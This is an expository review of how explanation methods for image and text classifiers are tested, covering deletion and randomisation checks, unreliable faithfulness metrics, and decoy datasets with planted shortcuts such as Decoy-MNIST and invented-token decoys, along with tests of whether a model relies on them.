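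Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the deleted area strongly affects accuracy after retraining. When they deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% if the deleted pixels were randomly scattered and 28% if they formed a single random rectangle. Neither deletion depended on what any network had learned. They also blurred the heatmaps from several explanation methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model and should not improve a method's score. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the average score on ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81, though some of the improvements were small.

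ROAR measures roughly how much the highlighted pixels contribute to predicting the label from this dataset. That can help a developer decide what to do about a known shortcut. If covering the stamp in every image and retraining barely lowers accuracy, the developer can train without it, although the new network may have found another shortcut.

### Randomising the model

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that requires no deletion. As Dembinsky and colleagues describe it, the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanation heatmaps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so if the heatmap stays the same, it was not showing what the network had learned. Another version compares explanations from a network trained on the correct labels with those from a network that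 can only memorise noise because its labels were shuffled.

These checks are good at catching methods that only describe the image. An edge detector, for instance, can produce a convincing heatmap by tracing the outlines of objects, but it doesn't use the network, so its output would be the same before and after randomisation.

Passing is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the check measures only whether the explanation changes, not whether it was correct. Suppose a method passes because its pixel rankings before and after randomisation are almost uncorrelated. Reversing both rankings leaves the correlation unchanged, so a method that always ranked the most important pixels last would also pass. A method that responded to the network's use of lung tissue but ignored its use of the stamp could pass too.

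In a complementary check by Kindermans and colleagues (2019), which Dembinsky and colleagues also describe, the tester shifts all the inputs by a constant and adjusts the first layer to compensate, so the later computations and the output stay the same. An explanation that changes anyway is responding to something other than the network's behaviour. Both checks are reasonable ways to rule out bad methods before running harder tests.

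### Agreement between explanation methods

Researchers often validate a new explanation method by comparing its scores with those of an established one, usually SHAP. This assumes that the established method is correct. Others run several methods and treat agreement as evidence that all of them are right, which assumes that the methods would not all make the same mistake.

Explanation methods can easily agree with one another and all be wrong. Suppose a network relies on a solid black square that one hospital adds to the grey corner of its X-rays. Integrated gradients with a black baseline and gradient times input both give the square a score of zero, because black pixels have the value zero. If LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image by painting them black, hiding the square doesn't change the image, so they also assign it no importance.

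Disagreements like the one over "eastwood" are common. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods also disagreed when Sielemann and colleagues compared two traffic sign networks of the same type, one trained on signs in likely surroundings and the other on signs in random surroundings. The first network placed a smaller share of its attribution on the sign than the second according to SHAP (0.63 against 0.66), but a larger share according to Grad-CAM (0.59 against 0.55).

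Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods define importance differently. This is fair for the exact scores but less persuasive for shortcuts, because whether a network's diagnoses depend on a stamp on the X-ray has an answer under any definition of importance. Disagreement between methods is useful for finding candidate shortcuts. If only one method highlights the corner of the X-ray, the developer can edit that corner and check whether the diagnosis changes.

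### How reliable the measures are

Measures of faithfulness don't rank explanation methods in a similar order, as they should if they all captured the same property. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports a comparison in which one method ranks second on one measure and sixteenth on another. A researcher could therefore present that method as one of the best or one of the worst by choosing the measure.

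Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite four studies that tested whether popular metrics measure what their inventors intended. They report that all four, despite examining different sets of metrics, found that many widely used metrics have limited reliability and give inconsistent results across experiments. They attribute this largely to the lack of an external answer to compare with.

Dembinsky and colleagues' review catalogues metrics but does not test them against each other. Eighteen of its 41 groups of metrics aim directly at faithfulness, with no accepted way to choose among them, and few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. The review recommends using several metrics together and comparing the results with those for random explanations. This is sensible, but metrics that all depend on deletion could all miss redundant cues.

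Only two of the 41 groups require the tester to know the correct explanation beforehand. One uses models simple enough to read. The other uses datasets that come with an answer and has 119 sources, more than any other group. Researchers built the answer into some of these datasets, but in others people annotated what they thought the answer should be, and these annotations, like any other human rationale, may not match the model's decision basis.

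## How a decoy is designed and planted

Researchers who plant a shortcut themselves know part of the correct explanation in advance. The planted shortcut, called a decoy, is an artificial feature or pattern tied to a label so that a model will learn to rely on it. Researchers usually plant it in the training data, and the altered collection is called a decoy dataset. They can also damage a model directly by tampering with its weights, but Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that such a model makes wrong predictions, which ordinary performance metrics reveal. A model that has learned a decoy makes right predictions for the wrong reasons, at least while the decoy is present, and explanation methods are supposed to uncover this kind of failure.

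The best-known decoy is a small grey square. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, started from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and added a square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit *y*:

$$\text{shade} = 255 - 25y$$

In the training images, the digit 0 got a white square (255 on a scale where 0 is black), a 5 got a mid-grey one (130) and a 9 got a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the shade was random. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. The same kind of network had scored 98% in training and 96% in testing on the original digits.

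Ross and colleagues built Decoy-MNIST mainly to show that a penalty during training could stop a network from using features a person had marked as irrelevant, not to grade explanation methods. The decoy gave them a feature to suppress. Later researchers reused the dataset, sometimes in a different form. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in all four corners and reports a test accuracy of 72.5%. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) keeps the original design, with a square in one random corner, and reports 60.1%. The networks also differed, so results on "Decoy-MNIST" from different papers are not directly comparable.

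Rieger and colleagues also planted decoys in text. They took a collection of sentences from film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and made three versions of it:

- In the first, they inserted the word "text" at a random place in every positive training sentence and "video" in every negative one. Accuracy on unaltered test sentences was 56.6%, not much better than guessing.
- In the second, "the" and "a" were the indicators, each appearing in only one class. Accuracy was 57.8%.
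- In the third, they used "he" and "she", which occur in only about 2% of the training data. Accuracy on test sentences with these pronouns was 64.2%, and accuracy on the other sentences did not change.

By 2021 several groups were testing explanation methods on models with planted faults. Idahl and colleagues objected that the results of such tests depend on the faults, yet nobody had carefully studied how to design them. They called for a shared collection of models with verified faults, so that explanation methods could be tested on the same cases. They set out how to describe a decoy and what a good one for text should be like, but they did not build the collection.

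### Applicability, productivity and coverage

Idahl and colleagues describe a decoy with three numbers, which they adapted from work by Niven and Kao on accidental cues in a test of reasoning. Let $X$ be the dataset, $X^d$ the examples that contain the decoy *d*, and $n_k$ the number of examples in $X^d$ with label *k*. Then

$$a_d = |X^d|, \qquad p_d = \frac{\max_k n_k}{a_d}, \qquad c_d = \frac{a_d}{|X|}$$

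Applicability, $a_d$, is the number of examples containing the decoy. Productivity, $p_d$, is the share of those examples that have the most common label among them. Coverage, $c_d$, is the share of the dataset that contains the decoy.

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 film reviews in a dataset contain a planted word, and 380 of those 400 are positive. The decoy's applicability is 400, its productivity is 380/400 = 0.95, and its coverage is 400/10,000 = 0.04.

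A model that answers "positive" whenever it detects the planted word will classify 380 of the 400 reviews correctly. How much this helps depends on how well the model could do without the word. If it would classify 360 of these reviews (90%) correctly from the rest of the text, the decoy lets it classify 20 more correctly, which is 0.2% of the dataset. With a coverage of 0.4, the same decoy would add 200 correct reviews, or 2%. Coverage also affects how quickly a person can find the decoy. At a coverage of 0.04, only one in 25 randomly chosen explanations would involve a review with the planted word.

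A decoy's productivity means little unless it is compared with that of a word unrelated to the label. In a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, an unrelated word has a productivity of about 0.5. But one of the datasets that Bastings and colleagues used consists of Wikipedia comments, of which 9% are toxic. An unrelated word there would have a productivity of about 0.91, so a decoy with 0.95 would be only slightly more informative.

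Clark and colleagues varied a watermark's productivity while holding its coverage fixed, using 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. In the dataset that made the watermark a shortcut, 3,840 dog pictures and 960 cat pictures had it, so its coverage was 0.5 and its productivity 0.8. The balanced dataset had the same coverage but a productivity of 0.5. It is a good control because it has just as many watermarked pictures, but the watermark is not linked to the label.

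A decoy also needs a precise definition before it can be counted. Every image in Decoy-MNIST has a square, so "has a square" has a coverage of 1 but a productivity of only about 0.1, because there are ten digits. A single shade, such as the white used for 0, has a coverage of about 0.1 and a productivity of 1.

### Easy for the model to learn, hard for people to spot

Idahl and colleagues want a decoy to be both adoptable and natural.

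A decoy is adoptable if a model is likely to learn it. Training favours rules that reduce the model's errors, so the decoy should be simpler than the intended solution or reduce errors substantially more, and it should occur often enough to affect the model's overall error. Adoptability also depends on the type of model, since a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, can't learn a decoy based on a word's position.

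It is hard to predict which rule a network will learn. Ross and colleagues made a toy dataset of 5-by-5-pixel images that two rules classified equally well. In one class, the four corner pixels were all the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule in every training run. The top-row rule would therefore have failed as a decoy, even though it had the same coverage and productivity as the corner rule.

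A perfect correlation between the decoy and the label does not guarantee that a model relies only on the decoy. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues made a dataset in which every bird was in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and they treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on this dataset and found that it was highly accurate when given only the backgrounds and also when given only the animals, so an explanation that highlighted the dog was not clearly wrong. In their own experiments, Zhou and colleagues randomly reassigned labels to make the original features less predictive.

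Idahl and colleagues also want a decoy to be natural, for two reasons. If it could never occur in real data, results from it might not apply to real shortcuts. And if people can spot it by reading the data, they don't need an explanation to find it. Rieger and colleagues' first decoy produced sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level", and anyone who reads a few of these will suspect the word "text". The pronoun decoy is less obvious, but it produced a sentence about Al Pacino that begins "pacino is the best she's been in years".

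A decoy word that is frequent, distinctive and always paired with the same label is easy for a model to learn, but the same properties make people notice it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a similar trade-off across existing datasets, where shortcuts that people can easily see tend to be simple.

Idahl and colleagues made a more natural decoy by deleting every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The remaining sentences were all written by people, but "movie" now appears only in positive ones, so its productivity is 1. Its coverage is below 3.3%. When they trained a BERT model on this dataset, its accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" fell to 47.5%. For comparison, an ordinarily trained BERT model in Bastings and colleagues' experiments scored 93.1% on test sentences from a version of the same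 collection. One would expect a score of roughly 47.5% from a model that called every sentence with "movie" positive, because it would be right only about the sentences that really were positive.

The "movie" decoy shows that a model can learn a rare and inconspicuous shortcut. But deletion gives the researcher less control, since a word's coverage can't be much higher than its natural frequency. Deletion also leaves legitimate evidence for the label in place. In "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie", a model may use "funny" and "enjoyable" in addition to "movie", so it is unclear which word a faithful explanation should rank first.

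A decoy must look natural when people have to find the shortcut, because they might spot an unnatural one without the explanation's help. Naturalness matters less when a program compares the explanation with the known answer, since an odd sentence doesn't affect the comparison. Even then, an unnatural decoy gives weaker evidence about how a method would perform on real shortcuts.

### Three shortcuts made from invented words

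Bastings and colleagues gave up some naturalness to be surer of the correct answer, but they still modelled their decoys on a real problem. Classifiers trained on film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" indicates a bad review only when the words of the rating appear close together and in order, so a test that uses only single words would miss this kind of shortcut.

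Their decoys are made from tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes as units. The three types can be described with invented tokens A, B and C:

| Type | Negative label | Positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | A is present | B is present |
| Token in context | A and C are both present | B and C are both present |
| Ordered pair | A comes before B | B comes before A |

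To plant an ordered pair in a dataset of 10,000 reviews, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Add A and B to the model's vocabulary. Because the tokens are new, no existing review can contradict the rule.
2. Copy a random review and choose at random whether A or B will come first.
3. Insert the two tokens at random positions in that order, at most 50 tokens apart.
4. Label the copy according to the rule, whatever the review says. A glowing review with A before B becomes negative.
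5. Repeat until there are 2,000 synthetic reviews, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
6. Insert a single A or B into some of the ordinary reviews without changing their labels.

The fourth step makes the model very likely to learn the decoy. The order of the tokens is random, so in a balanced dataset about half of the synthetic reviews have a label that contradicts their text. The text doesn't help the model predict the label in these examples, while the decoy always gives the correct label.

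Bastings and colleagues chose the 20% figure without tuning it. They wanted enough synthetic examples for the model to learn the rule, but not so many that it would get worse at classifying ordinary text. Averaged over the three types of shortcut, accuracy on the original test data fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points for any combination of model and dataset.

The last step applies only to the two types that involve more than one token. Bastings and colleagues say they scatter single tokens through the ordinary data because the model might treat synthetic reviews as a separate kind of input if the invented tokens appeared only there.

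Scattering also helps ensure that the model learns the token-in-context rule. Otherwise, A would appear only with C, so a model could ignore C and learn the simpler rule that A means negative. Ordinary reviews that contain A but not C, some positive and some negative, make that simpler rule unreliable.

Under the ordered-pair rule, the presence of A has a productivity of about 0.5 in a balanced dataset, but "A before B" has a productivity of 1.

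Bastings and colleagues planted each of the three types in three datasets, making nine versions. One dataset consisted of film-review sentences averaging 20 tokens, another of full film reviews about ten times as long, and the third of the Wikipedia comments. A two-token rule is the same in all three, but in a long review an explanation method has to pick those two tokens out of many more candidates.

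A decoy can be an existing word instead of an invented one if the data contain no counterexamples. Bastings and colleagues mention "not" as a possible sign of a negative review, which would work only if no positive review contained it. Idahl and colleagues met this condition for "movie" by deleting the counterexamples.

These decoys are all words or word combinations, partly because attribution methods score words. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could work out even a simple grammatical rule, such as one about a certain kind of phrase in a certain position, from a dozen highlighted texts.

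### Tags, stripes and blur

Researchers can plant a decoy in an image by adding an object or changing how part of the picture looks. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a function that takes an image and its label and returns an altered image. For example, the function might add a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who has not reached puberty and leave the other X-rays unchanged. A network trained to estimate bone age could then recognise that group by the tag. The other two decoys were vertical stripes and a blurred background, and the other images were knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

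Zhou and colleagues planted five kinds of decoy in photographs of birds. Each imitates something that might happen by accident when people collect images:

| Decoy | Possible accidental cause | Weakest to strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark reading "IMG" and four random digits | Photographer's or organisation's mark | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |
| Vertical stripe of random pixels | Compression or lost data | 2% to 10% of the stripe's pixels replaced |
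| Vertical stripe with shifted colours | Faulty colour conversion | Hue shifted by 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Darkened centre | Time of day or artificial lighting | Brightness lowered by 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Blurred edges | Camera movement or artistic editing | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |

The hue and brightness figures are on scales from 0 to 1. Within each kind, Zhou and colleagues vary the decoy's strength but keep the affected area the same, so they can test whether explanation methods find a more visible decoy more easily.

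Zhou and colleagues call the pixels that a decoy alters its "effective region", and a correct explanation should highlight that region. But a network can also use the absence of a decoy. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. For a negative image, a faithful heatmap would then highlight the empty strip at the top, and a researcher who expected it to highlight the watermark at the bottom would wrongly count this as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere that a decoy could have appeared in any class. By the same reasoning, the correct region in Decoy-MNIST would be all four corners, since the square can appear in any of them.

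Decoys made by changing the background have a further problem, because cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background. Zhou and colleagues note that a network could recognise the dog from this outline, so one can't treat the outline as belonging only to the animal or only to the background.

Adebayo and colleagues class tags and stripes as visible decoys and blur as non-visible. People can see a strong blur, but it does not look like a separate object added to the image. When a heatmap highlights a tag, a person can immediately name the likely shortcut. But if it highlights a blurred lawn behind a dog, the network may be using the blur, the grass or the colour green, and the heatmap looks much the same in each case.

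The cue in a blur is also spread across pixels, because blurring removes fine detail and leaves neighbouring pixels unusually similar. Attribution methods score individual pixels or patches and cannot express that similarity.

A large affected area also makes scoring harder. If a blur covers 60% of an image, a heatmap that spreads its attribution at random will put about 60% of that attribution in the correct region, compared with only about 2% for a watermark that covers 2% of the image. Researchers therefore have to compare a method's score with the share of the image that the region covers.

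### The range of decoy datasets

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (December 2024) lists nine decoy datasets. Eight are for image classification, mostly variants of MNIST or of a similar collection of clothing pictures. The ninth is for text-to-image models, and pairs QR codes, watermarks and patches of text with certain outputs. The survey also lists datasets with more complex shortcuts, such as rendered scenes in which an object's colour or shape is tied to the class, and factory sensor data in which press speed predicts product quality.

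The survey divides shortcuts into three grades. A perfect shortcut occurs in only one class and in every example of that class. A semi-perfect one also occurs in only one class, but may be missing from some of its examples. A soft shortcut is an imperfect correlation, like the watermark that was more common on dog images than on cat images. Perfect and semi-perfect shortcuts both have a productivity of 1 and differ in coverage. The "movie" decoy is semi-perfect because many positive sentences don't contain the word.

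According to the survey, researchers still use the few existing datasets in slightly different ways and under different assumptions, which makes fair comparison hard. The shared collection that Idahl and colleagues called for in 2021 would have addressed this problem.

More recent work still relies on the early designs. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) uses Decoy-MNIST to test a new way of training models not to use shortcuts, and adds two datasets built on the same pattern. In one of them, Decoy DERM, each picture of a skin lesion has a patch in the corner whose colour matches the diagnosis in training but not in testing. This resembles a real shortcut. Rieger and colleagues report that about half of the benign images in a widely used skin cancer collection contain colourful patches, while none of the malignant ones do. Their figures give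 the real patches a productivity of 1 and a coverage of about 0.45. In Decoy DERM, by contrast, every image has a patch.

The other new dataset, Decoy IMDB, has 50,000 film reviews. Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In each test review, they inserted one of the two words at random. An ordinarily trained model had an average accuracy of 50.02% across groups of test reviews and 0.1% in the worst group. One would expect these results if the model relied only on the planted word and the reviews in the worst group had the word that didn't match their sentiment. This decoy is about as easy for a model to adopt as a decoy can be, but it has the same weakness as "text" and "video", because anyone who read a few of the training reviews would spot it.

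## Establishing that the model relies on the decoy

A model trained on a decoy dataset may ignore the decoy. If researchers then score explanation methods as though the model used it, a faithful explanation will look like a failure. They therefore have to verify adoption, meaning that the model has learned the decoy and uses it. The main decoy experiments do this in three ways, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

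### Three tests of adoption

Idahl and colleagues suggest training one model on the decoy dataset and another on the original dataset, then comparing their accuracy on the original data. A model that relies on the decoy should do substantially worse there, because the decoy is absent or misleading. This happened with Rieger and colleagues' "text" and "video" decoy.

The test can easily miss a rare decoy. The "movie" decoy reduced accuracy to 47.5% on sentences containing the word, but fewer than 3.3% of sentences contain it. If an ordinary model gets about 93% of those sentences right, the decoy lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.033 × (93 − 47.5), or about 1.5 percentage points. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, which had no decoy, differed by almost as much on ordinary test data, so the drop is obvious only to someone who knows to check the sentences containing "movie".

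Idahl and colleagues' test can miss a model's reliance on a decoy made from invented tokens. Ordinary reviews never contain the tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted, so a model that has learned the rule never applies it to them. This helps explain why their models lost little accuracy on the original data, at most 0.6 percentage points on average and in some cases nothing. Their protocol requires the two models to perform about equally well on that data. Under Idahl and colleagues' test, the same result would count as a sign that the model had not adopted the decoy.

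A model's accuracy can also fall even if it hasn't learned to use the decoy. If researchers weaken the original evidence by randomly changing labels, a model that ignores the decoy will learn little from the altered data, so it will do badly on the original data too.

**Accuracy where only the decoy predicts the label.** Bastings and colleagues instead use a test set in which every review contains the planted tokens and the tokens alone determine the label. They require two results:

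1. The model trained on the decoy dataset gets close to 100% of these reviews right.
2. A model of the same type, trained on the original data, does no better than chance on the same reviews.

The worst of Bastings and colleagues' models reached 99.7%, while every model trained on the original data scored 50%. The 50% shows that the rest of the text didn't help, so the high scores couldn't have come from the reviews themselves. If each review had kept its own label and received a matching token, a model could have ignored the tokens and still been right about 93% of the time. The researchers also tried test sets in which the tokens always contradicted the review's original label, with very similar results.

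**The spurious score.** In their 2022 study of tags, stripes and blur, Adebayo and colleagues add the decoy to an input and observe whether the prediction changes. Each decoy goes with one class, *j*. For a model *f*, an input *x* without the decoy and the same input $x^{+}$ with it, the spurious score is

$$\text{SC} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

The score is the chance that adding the decoy moves an input into the decoy's class, among inputs the model had put in another class. Suppose the decoy is a hospital tag that goes with hand X-rays of children before puberty, and a network puts 150 untagged X-rays in older age groups. If adding the tag moves 135 of them into the pre-puberty group, the score is 135/150 = 0.9.

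Adebayo and colleagues count a model as reliant on a decoy if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three decoys. Unlike the other two tests, this one needs no second model for comparison.

However, the score counts only changes in the predicted class. If the tag raised the probability of the pre-puberty group from 5% to 30% on every X-ray but another group stayed ahead, the score would be 0. The network could then be classed as normal even though the tag affects all its outputs. Because researchers use normal models to count false alarms, a method that correctly gave the tag a faint highlight for this network could be recorded as raising one.

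### Using the decoy and using nothing else

The three tests can disagree because they don't all measure the same kind of reliance. Suppose some of the training X-rays for a cancer detector have a tag that reveals the diagnosis, with one tag for cancer and another for healthy. A network that goes by the tissue is right 90% of the time. Three hypothetical networks would get these results:

| What the network does | Accuracy on untagged images | Accuracy where only the tags predict the label | Spurious score of the cancer tag |
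|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tags | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Follows a tag if there is one, otherwise the tissue | 90% | 100% | 1 |
| Follows a tag if there is one, otherwise guesses | 50% | 100% | 1 |

Accuracy on untagged images shows whether the network can still do the task without the decoy. It separates the last network from the other two, but it can't distinguish a network that ignores the tags from one that always follows them. The other two tests can tell these apart. Bastings and colleagues' models resemble the network in the middle row. That case is probably also the most realistic, because people would easily notice a shortcut that ruined performance on ordinary data.

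None of the tests shows that a network uses only the decoy, even on images that contain it. Suppose a fourth network adds up the evidence, with the tag contributing 5 points and the tissue at most 1. The tag always outweighs the tissue, so this network gets the same results as the one in the middle row. But the tissue still affects its output, and a faithful explanation of a tagged image would attribute some of that output to the tissue.

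How much this matters depends on how strictly a study defines a correct explanation. Bastings and colleagues require only that a method rank the planted tokens highest, which is fair if those tokens can override the rest of the review. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues compares heatmaps with an ideal that gives all the importance to the decoy. A spurious score above 0.85 does not justify that ideal, because the ideal would penalise a faithful heatmap for the fourth network.

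### The dispute over dogs and birds

The dataset with birds in front of the sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest led to an open disagreement about whether the model's reliance on the decoy had been established. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small image network on this dataset, then tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. The network gave the label paired with the background 97% of the time, and they concluded that it had learned to associate each animal with its background.

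They then compared each method's heatmap with a mask that assigned all the importance to the background. A second version weighted each background pixel by the importance the method gave it when the picture had no animal. Under both versions, any importance given to the animal counts as a mistake.

The 97% shows that the background is enough for the network, but not that the animal is irrelevant. Showing that would also require the network to do no better than chance when given only the animals, and Zhou and colleagues found that it does better.

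This is not very surprising, because dogs and birds are easy to tell apart. The same type of network had reached 94% on ordinary pictures of them, so the planted background was only slightly more useful than the animals. Zhou and colleagues criticise a 2019 benchmark by Yang and Kim for a similar reason. In that benchmark, a planted object appeared in a certain kind of scene, and Yang and Kim expected the object to be rated as very important, but a network could have recognised the scene and ignored the object.

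The dogs-and-birds experiment still has some value despite Zhou and colleagues' objection. The network could clearly use the background, so a method that gave the background no importance would have been suspect. But the experiment can't show that a method was wrong to highlight the dog. A picture of a dog in front of the sky would have been more informative, because the dog and the sky would favour different answers.

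### Changing labels so that the model needs the decoy

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by making the original evidence less useful. They first keep each label with probability *r* and otherwise switch it to the other class, a step they call label reassignment. They then add the decoy according to the new label, for example by putting a watermark on every image that is now positive.

It sets a limit on how well a classifier can do without the decoy. Suppose a classifier recognises the original class with probability *q*. It matches the new label if it was right and the label stayed the same, or if it was wrong and the label was switched. Its accuracy is therefore

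$$qr + (1-q)(1-r)$$

Because the switching is random, the original image contains no information about which labels changed. The expression is highest either at *q* = 1, where it equals *r*, or at *q* = 0, where it equals 1 − *r*. So the expected accuracy without the decoy can't exceed max(*r*, 1 − *r*).

When *r* = 0.5, the expression is 0.5 whatever *q* is, so even a perfect bird expert would do no better than chance. When *r* = 0.7, a perfect expert would score 70%, and one who recognised 90% of the birds would score 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. The watermark always matches the new label, so a model that uses it can score 100%. A model that reliably beats the perfect expert's score must be using the watermark.

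The invented-token experiments rely on the same idea. Bastings and colleagues label their synthetic reviews by the planted tokens, regardless of the reviews' content, which amounts to *r* = 0.5 for those reviews. Their clean models score 50%, the limit that Zhou and colleagues derive. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they leave the labels of ordinary reviews alone, so their models still have a real task to learn.

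**Luck on a small test set.** A classifier that ignores the decoy can exceed the limit by chance. Zhou and colleagues bound this risk with the binomial distribution. For *N* test images and a limit of $p^{*}$, the chance of getting at least *k* images right without the decoy is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^{*})^{n} (1-p^{*})^{N-n}$$

Their test sets have 100 images of each of two bird species, so *N* = 200. The formula gives these values:

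| Accuracy on 200 images | Chance without the decoy, *r* = 0.5 | Chance without the decoy, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 75% | less than one in a trillion | 7% |
| 95% | about 10<sup>−44</sup> | about 6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> |

An accuracy of 75% is conclusive evidence that the model relies on the decoy when *r* is 0.5, but weak evidence when *r* is 0.7, because about seven in 100 networks that ignored the decoy could then reach 75% by luck. Luck is not a realistic explanation for an accuracy of 95% at either value of *r*.

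In their main image experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with *r* = 0.5, each with one of five decoys and a random pair of similar species. They evaluated explanations only for the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. The other 30% didn't learn their decoy well enough, even though the data contained no other useful evidence, so assuming that every network relied on its decoy would have made the ground truth wrong for many of them.

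A network that passes this test would also pass the one based on the spurious score. With *r* = 0.5, each image was equally likely to have or lack the decoy. If a network is wrong 5% of the time on average, it can be wrong on at least one version of at most 10% of images. For the remaining 90%, adding the decoy switches the answer from negative to positive, so the spurious score is at least 0.9.

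When *r* = 0.5, an almost perfect network gets practically all its accuracy from the decoy, so an explanation method should assign practically all the importance to the decoy. When *r* is higher, the original image also has some predictive value, and there is no single correct split. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to calculate a range for the split, treating the decoy and the original image as two players who share the credit for the network's accuracy.

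For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, 1 with the decoy alone and 1 with both. With the original image alone it is some number $a$, which is at most *r*. Averaging each player's contribution over the two orders in which they can join gives

$$v_{\text{decoy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5) + (1-a)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5-a)$$

$$v_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a-0.5) + (1-1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-0.5)$$

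These add up to 0.5, so the decoy's share of the total is 1.5 − *a*. Since *a* is at most *r*, the share is at least 1.5 − *r*. The decoy should therefore get all the credit when *r* = 0.5, at least 80% when *r* = 0.7, and at least half when *r* = 1.

The last case is relevant to the dogs and birds dataset because nobody had changed its labels. By this standard, an explanation that split the credit equally between the background and the animal would have been acceptable, although scoring against the mask would have counted half of that credit as wrong.

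The range is a looser guide than the accuracy limit because it divides up the network's accuracy over many images, whereas a heatmap divides up the network's output for one image. Zhou and colleagues also say that one step, the accuracy of 1 for the decoy alone, comes from applying the Shapley formula mechanically, and they leave open whether this is reasonable.

Label reassignment makes the answer key more reliable but the test less realistic. Training with *r* = 0.5 does not reward a network for learning anything about birds, whereas a network with a real shortcut has usually learned some of the intended evidence too. A higher *r* makes the test more realistic, but the correct explanation can then only be specified as a range.

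### When a missing mark is the evidence

The accuracy limit shows that a network uses the decoy, but not which part of the image it relies on. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, only positive images have the decoy. With *r* = 0.5, nothing else distinguishes the classes, so a network can recognise a negative image only by the decoy's absence. The correct explanation for half of the test images therefore highlights a region where nothing was added.

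Zhou and colleagues therefore score a heatmap against the joint effective region, which covers every pixel that any of the possible decoys could have changed in that image:

$$\phi_{\cup}(x) = \bigcup_{l} \phi_l(x)$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the set of pixels that decoy *l* would change in image *x*. The pixels outside the region carry no information about which decoy the image received, so they can't explain accuracy above the limit.

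The watermark can appear anywhere within a rectangle, so the region includes the whole rectangle. This makes the test more lenient, because a heatmap that highlighted an empty part of the rectangle would get a perfect score even if the network had used a watermark elsewhere in it.

Invented tokens raise the same problem, but Bastings and colleagues' two accuracy results together solve it for the single-token shortcut. Token A means negative and token B means positive, so a model could do well on the synthetic test set by relying only on B and classifying every review without it as negative. The answer key, which puts A at the top of the ranking for negative reviews, would then be wrong. But such a model would also classify every ordinary review as negative, because ordinary reviews don't contain B. The actual models lost little accuracy on ordinary reviews, so they must have responded to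 A. That small loss would not by itself be evidence that a model had adopted the shortcut.

### A perfect score with some of the features ignored

Zhang and colleagues object to the approach of designing data and then training a model on it. In a small example of the Rashomon effect, a network that learns to recognise squares could reach perfect accuracy by using the entire square, its straight sides or just its corners.

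Zhang and colleagues' demonstration uses only two training images, one for each class. One image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The trained network classified both images correctly. The researchers then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network still classified the edge objects correctly every time but did no better than guessing on the central ones, so an answer key that included the central objects would have been wrong.

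Two images are enough to refute the claim that perfect accuracy guarantees the use of every designed feature, but not to show how often a model reaches perfect accuracy without using them all in realistic training. Whether this damages a decoy test depends on what the test measures.

Zhang and colleagues include Zhou and colleagues' work among the designs that offer no guarantee, but with *r* = 0.5, the accuracy limit guarantees that a successful network uses something inside the joint effective region. The network might use only the "I" of a watermark that reads "IMG" and four digits. Zhou and colleagues' main measure for images is the share of a heatmap's total importance that falls inside the region, so a heatmap that highlighted only the "I" would still score 100%. Zhang and colleagues' objection would be much more serious for a test that expected a method to highlight every pixel of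 the watermark.

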